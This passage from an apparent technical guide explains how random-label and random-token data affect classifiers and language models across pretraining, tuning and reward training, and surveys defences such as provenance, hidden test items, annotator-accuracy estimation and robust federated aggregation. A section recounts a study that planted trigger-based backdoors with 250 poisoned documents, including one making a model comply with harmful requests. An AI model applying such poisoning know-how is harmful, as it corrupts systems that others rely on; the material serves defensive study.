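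An attacker who can't craft samples can give them all the same label instead of random ones. The samples' effects then add up, much as those of the dictionary messages did, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. But a count of the labels is more likely to reveal this flood than one with random labels.

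## Random noise in the training of language models

Language models train on far more text than anyone can check, and some of it is gibberish. Decoding errors, neglected websites and strings such as hash codes put random characters into text collected from the web, and some campaigns deliberately feed bad text to web crawlers. Although gibberish has no explicit labels, it acts as a series of uninformative samples when a language model trains on it.

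### Every next token is a label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict each token from the text before it. This is a classification task in which the preceding text is the input, the next token is the label, and every token in the vocabulary is a class. A document of 1,000 tokens provides 999 labelled examples without an annotator.

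If the tokens on a page are drawn at random, each is independent of those before it, so every position is an uninformative sample. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely, a model can do no better than give each a probability of 1/50,000, for a loss of 10.8.

Flattened probabilities matter more for a language model than they did for the leaf classifier. A language model usually generates text by sampling each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can output a wrong token even when the right one is still the most likely.

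### Separate gibberish does little harm

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) on OpenWebText, which contains 8 billion tokens of text from web pages. They added sequences of random tokens until noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, equivalent to flood ratios of about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25. Most tokens were equally likely to appear in the noise, but about 100 appeared more often, to imitate real garbage from the web.

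With 5% noise, the loss on clean text was only about 0.2% higher than without noise, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. If the clean model's loss were 3, a 1% increase would mean the noisy model typically gave the right token about 3% less probability. The difference was smaller between models trained on the same amount of clean text, so part of the increase came from using training steps on noise instead of clean text.

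Ru and colleagues explain this by assuming that clean text and noise never overlap, so that no prefix found in one occurs in the other. Suppose a model trained on clean text gives the right token a typical probability of p_c in clean text and p_n in noise. Learning to predict the noise better raises p_n by ε/k and lowers p_c by ε, where k sets the price of the trade. The trade doesn't reduce the total loss as long as the noise share satisfies

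ρ ≤ kp_n/(p_c + kp_n).

Below this limit, the best model for the mixture is also the best model for clean text. For example, if p_c is 0.05, p_n is 0.00002 and k is 10,000, the limit is 80%. The paper argues that k is very large when the noise is hard to predict, but the limit depends heavily on the value of k.

The assumption can't be strictly true of very short prefixes, because almost any single token could begin a sensible sentence. But after a few random tokens, the context is clearly gibberish, and the model can handle it separately. In this respect the gibberish resembles the white noise that did not measurably harm Rolnick and colleagues' image networks.

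The model also had little chance of memorising the noise. With noise at a 20% share, the training data contained about 2 billion random tokens, which would take roughly 31 billion bits to store exactly. The model's weights, at 32 bits each, hold 4 billion bits. As one would expect, Ru and colleagues found that the loss on the random training text fell very slowly.

They tested their theory with noise that was easier to predict. Each token has a number, and they drew these numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 500, so the noise effectively came from about 2,000 tokens instead of 50,000. When it made up 5% of the training data, this noise raised the loss on clean text less than the original noise did, as the theory predicted. More surprisingly, models trained with noise had a lower loss on text from arXiv and Wikipedia than the model trained without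 it. This could be chance, because they did only one pretraining run for each kind and level of noise.

### A claim about later tasks

According to the paper's abstract, random noise may harm a model's performance on downstream tasks, which are the tasks people use it for after pretraining. To test this, the researchers froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal features. The table gives the average accuracy on four tasks, which involve classifying reviews by sentiment and newsgroup posts by topic.

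| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

The original random noise did not lower overall performance, even at 20%. The 1.5% decline that Ru and colleagues report appears only with Gaussian noise and a linear classifier. More than half of it comes from a single task, and it disappears when a small neural network is used on the same features. The Gaussian noise may have made the information in the features harder to extract with a linear classifier, without removing it. The table does not support the broader claim that random tokens harm later performance.

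### Noise that makes training collapse

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, studied divergence, in which a training run's loss climbs and doesn't come back down. This can waste all the computation spent on the run. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. Because divergence depends partly on chance, they repeated every configuration with 20 random seeds, which set the starting weights, among other things. Without added noise, no run diverged at any model size.

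They inserted random tokens between the real ones inside the documents. In models with 540 million parameters and a noise share of 55%, they varied the number of different noise tokens from five to the whole vocabulary of 200,000. Training diverged more often when there were fewer different noise tokens. The choice of the five tokens made little difference, from extremely common ones to ones that never occurred in the clean text. Inserting noise caused more divergence than overwriting real tokens with it.

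Noise drawn from a small vocabulary skews the labels toward a few tokens. With five noise tokens and a 55% noise share, each has a probability of about 11% at every position. By the mixture formula, each is then more likely than any real continuation whose probability in clean text is below about 24%. If the same noise were spread over 200,000 tokens, each would have a probability of about 0.0003%. This arithmetic explains how a small vocabulary distorts the model's predictions, but not why training diverges.

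Zhang and colleagues then used the five-token noise on models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. Larger models diverged more often, and models of every size diverged more often as the share of noise rose. Depth, the number of layers, mattered much more than width, the number of values each layer uses to represent a token. Widening a ten-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect on stability. Deepening a model from five to 35 layers made it far less stable, although its parameter count rose only from 1.1 to 2.5 billion. The 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with just 5% noise.

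That figure is three runs out of 20, compared with none out of 20 on clean data. A difference like this would arise by chance about 12% of the time if noise had no effect. Divergence rises steadily with the noise share across all the model sizes, which is stronger evidence than this one result.

### Telling noise from a high learning rate

An engineer whose run has diverged needs to know the cause, since too high a learning rate can have the same result. Zhang and colleagues found a clue in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The model compares a "query" vector q for the current token with a "key" vector k for each earlier one. The resulting score, or attention logit, is

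z = (q · k)/√d,

where d is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If one score is far above the rest, almost all the weight goes to a single token, which destabilises training.

The researchers recorded the largest attention logit at step 1,000, when the earliest divergences began. With noisy data, some runs diverged in any configuration whose largest logit exceeded about 1,800. With clean data and a high learning rate, the threshold was about 4,000, which noisy runs never reached. A diverged run with a largest logit of 2,500 therefore points to noisy data. Both thresholds held across several model sizes, but they depend on the training step at which the logit is measured. Earlier work on high learning rates found a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000.

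The diagnostic can show that noise is the likely cause, but it can't identify the bad documents. QK-layernorm is a partial remedy. It rescales the queries and keys before the model compares them, which keeps the logits small. In the 540-million-parameter models it prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. However, among runs that stayed stable without QK-layernorm, more noise still meant a higher loss on clean tokens. Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data wherever possible.

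### Reconciling the two pretraining studies

The two papers seem to disagree about whether random noise is dangerous, but they tested different things.

| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 124 million parameters in the main tests | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
| Noise share | 1% to 20% | 5% to 70% |
| Noise vocabulary | About 50,000 tokens, or effectively 2,000 | Mostly five tokens |
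| Position of the noise | Separate sequences | Inside real documents |
| Runs per setting | One | 20 |
| Main measure | Loss on clean text | Share of runs that diverged |

The position of the noise probably matters a great deal. A model can recognise a separate sequence of gibberish from its first few tokens. When noise is scattered through real sentences, a random token may follow any real one, so the noise appears in the same contexts as real text. The real tokens also become harder to predict, because noise interrupts the text before them.

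The number of runs matters too. If a configuration diverges 15% of the time, a single training run has an 85% chance of showing no divergence. Ru and colleagues could have missed a risk of that size, although their small models and broad noise vocabulary probably kept the risk low.

Neither paper tested the kind of noise that would be most relevant to an attacker, a large batch of separate documents made from a handful of tokens. Quantity would also be an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues based one of their learning-rate schedules on a run of 15 trillion tokens, 5% of which is 750 billion. Careless filtering seems a more likely source of so much noise than a single attacker.

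### Random answers in instruction tuning

Datasets are much smaller in the stages after pretraining. In instruction tuning, a model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. Suppose the grower tunes a model on 1,000 questions about plants with answers from her pathologist. A contributor then adds 9,000 real questions, each with an answer copied from some other question. Every answer is fluent and correct for some question, but independent of the question it is paired with.

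A model that fitted this mixture exactly would answer the given question in about 10% of cases and otherwise give a random answer from the pool. In practice, a pretrained model would probably answer the question more often, because it can already match answers to questions and fine-tuning often lasts only a few passes. Prior training may have similarly protected Khan and Misri's text classifier.

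### Coin tosses in preference data

Developers also collect preference data, in which a person sees two responses and marks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score each response. The first response's score minus the second's determines the predicted probability p that people prefer the first, and this difference is usually ln[p/(1 − p)].

Choosing between two responses is a two-class task, so the earlier formulas apply. Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer response A, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If a careless annotator doubles the dataset with random votes (α = 1), the share of votes for A falls to 70% and the difference shrinks to 0.85. A still scores higher, but developers often combine the scores with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and smaller differences carry less weight against a fixed penalty.

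Errors that follow a pattern are harder to handle than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a preference experiment in which the errors depended on features of the responses. In some settings these errors significantly degraded a leading noise-robust method, and a method with no explicit protection against noise often did better.

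### Random errors in rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question and a program checks them. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for that question's answers from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

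Suppose the checker rewards a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. The average advantage of being correct is then

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

If coin tosses replace a share ρ of the rewards, a and b are both ρ/2 and J is 1 − ρ, or 1/(1 + α), so the learning signal shrinks by the same factor as when uninformative samples are added to a set of labelled photographs. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the effect somewhat.

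The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review are mostly consistent with this account. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, equivalent to α = 4. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. When 50% of the rewards were reversed, making J zero, it learned nothing. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict. In other experiments with a fixed training budget, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

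An attacker who can only add questions with random answer keys may achieve very little. If the answer to a problem is a number, the model will almost never produce the random number in the key. All its answers then receive a reward of 0, which equals the group average, so GRPO makes no update. The added questions waste computation but don't teach the model anything false. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result from training on a model's own majority answers. Only 37% of those answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. Random keys for multiple-choice questions would do more harm, since the model would often match them by chance.

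Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging than random ones. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python" cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. This error rewarded the same behaviour every time, whereas random errors don't consistently favour any behaviour.

### When random rewards seemed to help

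Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards could improve a model. They gave each answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and some of these models got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain under random rewards to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one round of updates. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but the researchers argue that clipping tilts the updates towards whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code while reasoning, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when they contained code. Under random rewards, the share of answers containing code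 rose from 65% to 95.6%. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both models scored zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

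Part of the original gain also came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply reduced the untrained model's accuracy, so training could raise the score just by adapting the model to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that gains attributed to better reasoning should at least exceed those from ordinary prompting, which requires no training.

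Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains on synthetic arithmetic with OLMo-2. They compared a version of the model from the end of general pretraining with one from slightly later, after some training on more focused data. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of answers. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version's accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points from 2.5%, and the later version's rose by 4.5 points from 13.5%. The later version's best run reached 80%.

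The difference between 4.5 points on average and a best run of 80% is important because training with random rewards can produce a useful change by chance, but someone has to find the lucky run by testing the models against correct answers. That test supplies the information that the rewards lacked. The prompts also matter. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they made the whole prompt random, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

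In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The cause is still disputed, but a rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the reward labels are sound. Gupta and Joshi recommend training a comparison model on random rewards and testing on problems written after the model's pretraining data was collected.

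### Why 250 documents can be enough

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The attack worked equally well on the largest models, even though they trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This result seems to contradict the idea that poisoning requires a large volume of samples.

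Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The trained models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered an attack successful if perplexity increased by 50, and the 250 documents produced increases of more than 200.

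The documents contain the same kind of random tokens that Ru and colleagues used, but these documents are informative. Nobody could predict which random token comes next, but gibberish reliably follows the trigger. The trigger doesn't occur in ordinary text, so no clean document provides evidence against this pattern. Unlike in the vote among identical leaves, all the votes on what follows the trigger come from the attacker's documents, so adding clean data doesn't change the count.

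For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about 420,000 tokens. Making ordinary gibberish 5% of the same dataset would take about 14 billion tokens, more than 30,000 times as many. At that share, the small GPT-2 models barely got worse. The backdoor therefore requires far less data, but it affects only prompts that contain the trigger. The result doesn't show that 250 random documents without a trigger would do any harm.

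The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In a separate pretraining test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the full later training of a commercial model.

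## Screening the people and sources that supply labels

Grouping the photographs by contributor helps the grower find randomly assigned labels, which she can't recognise from a single photograph. Flooding the dataset takes thousands of samples, and most attackers have few sources to send them from. If her pathologist checks 20 photographs from one account and finds ten wrong labels, she has good reason to distrust the labels on the account's other 8,980 photographs.

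### How bulk samples arrive

Random labels are a familiar problem in paid annotation. On crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker might earn a few cents for sorting 30 images. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) describes "spammers" who submit arbitrary answers to collect the fee. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) suggests that random labels can also come from annotators who don't understand the criteria and from bots posing as people.

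Feedback buttons let users label data for free. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives a first-hand account of attacks on Gmail's spam filter. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Because the labels were all the same, these were single-label floods aimed at one kind of message. The spammers supplied the labels themselves, whereas the SpamBayes attackers relied on users to label their messages honestly. Bursztein doesn't give the number of reports or their effect on the filter.

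Security companies also train models on malware that anyone can submit to a shared platform. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes one incident in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files to extort money). Someone had used a tool called metame to make many variants of one malicious file, then submitted them to the platform VirusTotal within a short time. According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of the entry, most of the variants would not run, but several vendors still classified them as the ransomware, and the files poisoned the training data for models that identify it. The vendors supplied the labels, so the attacker controlled only the files. MITRE's summary gives no figure for the damage to any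 model.

Web crawlers collect pages from sites whose owners may object. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes traps for crawlers that ignore robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a site crawlers may visit. The maker of one trap told the outlet that every page a crawler takes from it uses resources that the crawler's owner has to pay for. The owner pays for this computing and storage whether or not the text harms a model.

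Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, aims to harm AI models by giving website owners links to poisoned data that they can hide in their pages. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Such code is misleading rather than uninformative, because each token still depends on the ones before it and a model could learn the bugs as a pattern. Landymore cites no measured effect on any model, and there may be no such measurement. He says it is unknown how widely the project will be adopted or how easily AI companies could filter the material out.

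In federated learning, participants train copies of a shared model on their own data. They send only the changes to the model's weights, called updates, to a server, which averages them into the next version. Participants can train on random labels because nobody else can inspect their data.

### Volume leaves a trace

At α = 9, an attacker must add 9,000 photographs to the grower's 1,000. If they all come from one account, that account supplies 90% of the training set. If the grower allows only 50 uploads per account, the attacker needs 180 accounts, and most will be new unless he has planned far ahead. Either pattern is visible in a log of uploads, however plausible the photographs look. In the VirusTotal case, the number of submissions in a short time was one of the first things investigators found.

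Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses, for example by capping the number of examples per user or giving each further example less weight. If a contributor's second photograph counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, all 9,000 weigh about as much as ten ordinary photographs. The same rule would reduce an honest contributor's 200 photographs to the weight of about six, so the grower might exempt people she knows.

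Rate limits and minimum account ages slow a flood. If new accounts must wait a month before they can upload, the attacker has to register them a month ahead. If 180 accounts appear in one week on a page that normally gains five, the grower will notice. Three new accounts a week may go unnoticed, but at that rate the attacker would need more than a year to register 180. He can avoid the wait by buying old accounts, possibly at a low price. Bursztein writes that the widespread use of rate limits is a major reason for the black markets in accounts and internet addresses.

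*WAPP* (2026), a study of a firewall that learns which web requests are normal, tested several limits of this kind. It did not involve a labelled classifier, so its figures are only suggestive. The training set had 1,080 clean requests and 116 poisoned ones, and the study combined two failure rates into a score on which 100% is best. Without any filter, the firewall scored 53%. Requiring requests from at least 50 addresses before learning a rule raised the score to only 57%, as did requiring them to span at least 12 hours. A cap of 30 requests per address made no difference at the level of poisoning tested. With all seven checks, the score was 90%, mostly because of checks on what the requests contained and how the existing firewall and the application had responded to them. In a simulated attack from 60 addresses over more than 12 hours, which met both the address and time requirements,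 only the check on content stopped the attacker.

### Records of origin

A provenance record shows each sample's origin, including the account that uploaded it, the time of upload and who assigned the label. This makes a flood of uninformative samples much easier to remove, though it doesn't prevent one. Once the grower learns that one contributor chose labels by tossing coins, she can delete all 9,000 of his photographs, including those that happen to have correct labels.

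The record is only as reliable as the identities in it. If the attacker spreads his uploads over 180 unconnected accounts, the grower has to discover each one separately. On the web, a domain is the nearest equivalent of an account, and an attacker who buys an expired domain also gets its age and reputation. Dataset builders can guard against this by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when they first list it, because the fingerprint will no longer match if the file changes.

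### Hidden test questions

Many companies that pay for labels mix in some items whose correct labels they already know. Raykar and Yu cite the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower as one that used this method. Annotators can't tell which items are tests, so they have to make an effort on all of them. Karger and colleagues note that an entrance exam doesn't ensure this, because a worker can pass it and then stop trying.

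Suppose the grower pays annotators to label her photographs, hides 20 test leaves among the photographs, and requires annotators to label at least 16 of those correctly. Someone who labels by tossing a coin passes about 0.6% of the time, so about one in 180 accounts doing this would get through. An annotator who is right 90% of the time passes 96% of the time. But an honest beginner who is right 80% of the time fails 37% of the time, even though his labels contain useful information.

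The test also needs balanced classes. If 18 of the 20 leaves are healthy, an annotator who marks everything "healthy" scores 90%. Annotators can also share the answers, particularly if the grower has only a small trusted set and reuses the same leaves.

Hidden tests work less well on an upload page, because contributors know which photographs are their own. An attacker could label the grower's test leaves carefully and label his own uploads at random. To catch him, the grower has to have someone check a sample of his uploads. That takes 20 checks if he uses one account, but 3,600 if a per-account cap has led him to use 180.

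### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If several people label the same leaves, the grower can learn something about their accuracy without knowing any correct answers. Careful annotators tend to agree with each other, whereas someone who answers at random agrees with everyone about equally often. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) applies this idea to medical records, where the true answer may be unavailable, by estimating the true labels and each annotator's error rates together.

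With two classes, the method describes each annotator by two numbers. Sensitivity, s, is the probability of answering "diseased" when the leaf is diseased, and specificity, t, is the probability of answering "healthy" when it is healthy. Raykar and Yu set out the steps:

1. For each leaf, start with a probability of disease equal to the share of annotators who answered "diseased".
2. To estimate an annotator's s, add up these probabilities over the leaves he called diseased and divide by their total over all leaves. Estimate t in the same way from the probabilities of health. The average probability of disease estimates π, the proportion of diseased leaves.
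3. Recalculate the odds of disease for each leaf. Start from π/(1 − π), multiply by s/(1 − t) for each annotator who answered "diseased", and multiply by (1 − s)/t for each who answered "healthy".
4. Convert the odds to probabilities and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose two careful annotators and three coin-tossers label eight diseased and eight healthy leaves, and the careful pair make no mistakes. For simplicity, suppose also that the coin-tossers give each of their eight possible combinations of answers once among the diseased leaves and once among the healthy ones. All three are then wrong on one diseased leaf and one healthy leaf, where they outvote the careful pair, so a majority vote mislabels two of the 16 leaves.

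In step 1, the outvoted diseased leaf has a 40% probability of disease. The probabilities for the eight diseased leaves add up to 5.6, and those for all 16 leaves add up to 8. Each careful annotator labelled only the eight diseased leaves as diseased, so step 2 estimates their sensitivity as 5.6/8, or 70%. It estimates each coin-tosser's sensitivity as 60%, which is above 50% because their own votes helped to set the probabilities. By symmetry, each annotator's estimated specificity equals their estimated sensitivity, and the estimate of π is one half.

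In step 3, a "diseased" answer from a careful annotator multiplies the odds of disease by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A "healthy" answer from a coin-tosser divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds for the outvoted leaf are therefore 2.33²/1.5³, or about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. One round therefore overturns the majority.

| Round | Estimated accuracy, careful pair | Estimated accuracy, coin-tossers | Probability that the outvoted leaf is diseased |
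|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 82% | 55% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 51% | 99.7% |

As the estimated accuracy of a labeller who answers by tossing a coin approaches 50%, the factor by which his answers multiply the odds approaches 1, so they have almost no effect. Real answers are less tidy, and with only 16 leaves, an unlucky set of coin tosses could make the method give wrong results.

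The method doesn't work with only one label per leaf, which is all the grower gets from her upload page. Step 1 sets every probability to 0 or 1 to match the only label, step 2 then rates every contributor as perfect, and further rounds change nothing. To use it, she would have to pay for second opinions on at least some of each contributor's leaves.

### A score for spammers

Raykar and Yu define a spammer as an annotator whose answers are statistically independent of the true label. This is close to the definition of an uninformative sample, applied to a person. With two classes, independence means that s = 1 − t, which leads to the spammer score

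S = (s + t − 1)².

The score is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator. In the example, the careful pair's score after three rounds is about 0.82 and the coin-tossers' is about 0.0004. With K classes, let a_ck be the probability that the annotator answers k when the true class is c. The score becomes

S = [1/(K(K − 1))] Σ_{c<c′} Σ_k (a_ck − a_c′k)²,

which is zero when the annotator gives the same mixture of answers for every true class.

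Accuracy would be a worse guide than this score. If 90% of leaves are healthy, an annotator who always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate, but his sensitivity is 0 and his specificity is 1, so his score is 0. An annotator who reverses every label has an accuracy of 0 but a score of 1, because his answers are fully informative once someone knows to reverse them. Dawid and Skene's method can reverse them automatically if enough of the other annotators are reliable.

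The grower could remove the lowest scorers and run the method again, but she would have to decide how many to remove. Raykar and Yu's algorithm, SpEM, needs no cut-off on the score. It starts with a statistical assumption that favours treating annotators as spammers, estimates from the data how strongly that assumption should apply to each one, and drops those for whom it is strongest. On simulated and real data, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used significantly fewer annotators.

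### How many labels each item needs

Karger and colleagues calculated how much redundancy an unreliable crowd requires. In their model, annotator j answers any two-class question correctly with probability p_j, and the quality of the crowd is

Q = E[(2p_j − 1)²],

which is the average spammer score when sensitivity and specificity are equal. If the crowd contains only perfect annotators and coin-tossers, Q is the proportion who are perfect. They proved that reaching an error rate ε takes a number of labels per item that grows in proportion to

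(1/Q) ln(1/ε),

and that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

The 1/Q is easiest to understand if the grower knows who is reliable, because she then needs only one reliable annotator per leaf. If one in ten is reliable, the chance that 38 annotators include none is about 1.8%. She would guess right on half of those leaves, so her error would be about 0.9%. A majority vote needs about 540 labels per leaf to get the error down to 1%, because it gives the coin-tossers equal weight. If two in ten are reliable, she needs 18 labels per leaf and a majority vote needs about 130. Halving the quality of the crowd roughly doubles the number of labels needed if the grower knows who is reliable, and quadruples it if she uses a majority vote. Karger and colleagues' method works without this knowledge, so it needs more labels than the ideal, but the number grows at the same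 1/Q rate.

They also found that choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't improve this growth rate if annotators come and go. It could help a great deal if the grower could recognise good annotators and hire them again, but they point out that a worker with a bad record can open a new account. Paying more doesn't solve the problem either, since an earlier experiment they cite found that higher pay brought faster answers but not better ones.

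### Colluding accounts and lone experts

Dawid and Skene's method, as Raykar and Yu describe it, assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. An attacker with several accounts can easily violate this assumption. The three coin-tossers in the example could be one person who tosses a single coin for each leaf and enters the result three times. Half of his answers would still be wrong, but each wrong answer would now have a three-to-two majority.

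After one round, the method estimates the colluding accounts' accuracy as 80% and the careful pair's as 70%. After two, the estimates are 96% and 54%. The careful pair now look like spammers, and every final label follows the colluding accounts' coin flips. A few test leaves with verified labels would expose the colluding accounts, because they would get about half of them wrong. Checking which accounts agree suspiciously often wouldn't help, because the careful pair also agree on every leaf.

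Honest specialists can suffer in the same way. If most annotators miss the early signs of a disease, their mistake becomes the consensus, and a pathologist who spots it appears to be raising false alarms. Karger and colleagues require the crowd to be right more often than wrong on average, and suggest that one could justify this by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. That definition may suit a question of taste, such as whether a picture is suitable for children, but not a diagnosis. The grower can protect her specialists by sending disputed leaves to the pathologist before she removes any annotator.

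### Participants in federated learning

In federated learning, nobody can compare annotators or test their labels, so the server can examine only the updates. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of random labels with no defence. It simulated 94 vehicles that learned to recognise malicious traffic-safety messages by exchanging models with nearby vehicles. The task had two classes, so flipping each label with probability one half made the labels random.

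Average accuracy fell from 80.0% to 75.3% when 25 vehicles had random labels, to 73.1% with 47 and to 71.7% with 70. Vehicles that each trained alone on clean data averaged 68.1%, which is lower than all of these figures. When the same 70 vehicles had all their labels reversed, accuracy fell to 53.1%. The experiment replaced labels instead of adding samples, and the researchers chose to corrupt the vehicles that performed best on their own, so an ordinary flood of uninformative samples might do less harm.

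Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Suppose seven growers train a shared model. For one weight, six of them send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. The seventh, who trained on labels chosen by coin toss, sends −5. The average is about 0.19, but the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives 1.02. Another method, clipping, shrinks any update that exceeds a set size.

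The median also counts each participant once, however much data they have, whereas the usual averaging method gives more weight to participants with larger datasets. If six growers have 1,000 photographs each and the seventh has 9,000 with random labels, the seventh grower's update would make up 60% of the weighted average. An attacker can regain that influence under the median by pretending to be many participants. A random-label update may also be small, because its gradients largely cancel out. A small update would not stand out as an outlier for the median to remove, and would mainly dilute what the others have learned.

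*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) looks for differences in how the submitted models behave. The server feeds random noise into each model and records the responses of its layers. A second network, trained on the shared model's responses, reconstructs each submitted model's responses, and the server excludes any participant whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average. The researchers tested this with 50 participants, 2% to 20% of whom had replaced every label with a randomly chosen wrong one. They report that accuracy stayed relatively high, while the accuracy of competing methods fell sharply as the number of attackers grew.

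The method assumes that most participants are honest, but its cut-off sets a tighter limit on how many malicious ones it can exclude at once. Cantelli's inequality, which the researchers cite, implies that fewer than a fifth of any set of values can lie more than two standard deviations above the average. The server can therefore exclude at most nine of 50 participants in one round, so when ten are malicious, at least one gets through. A lower cut-off would catch more attackers but also exclude more honest participants.

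Some honest participants will look unusual because their data are unusual. If only one of 20 growers has a particular leaf disease, her update is the only one that helps the model recognise it, and a median would discard most of what that update contains. FoolsGold instead gives less influence to participants whose updates are suspiciously alike. Hallaji and colleagues note that it sometimes flags honest participants, who could plausibly include neighbouring growers with the same crops and diseases. It might also miss attackers who each pick labels by tossing their own coin, since their updates would have little in common.

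## Checking the data before training

Random labels are easy to recognise in a group of 400 photographs, because they match the photographs no more often than chance. The best unit to inspect is therefore the batch, meaning the photographs that arrive together from one contributor, in one week or in one file from a supplier. The grower should inspect each batch before she adds it to the training set, because once she has merged 9,000 bad photographs with 1,000 good ones, any statistic she calculates for the whole set will mostly describe the bad ones.

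Many companies already check batches automatically, mostly to catch accidents. *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, which describes a validation system at Meta, attributes the corrupted features that appear in almost every new portion of a large, growing dataset to engineering bugs. Fast Forward Labs' *Two approaches for data validation in ML production* (2019) distinguishes bad data that crash a system from bad data that slowly make a model worse, which are harder to trace. A flood of uninformative samples belongs to the second group. The tools are useful against floods, but their record with accidental errors doesn't show how well they would perform against an attacker.

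### Formats, ranges and copies

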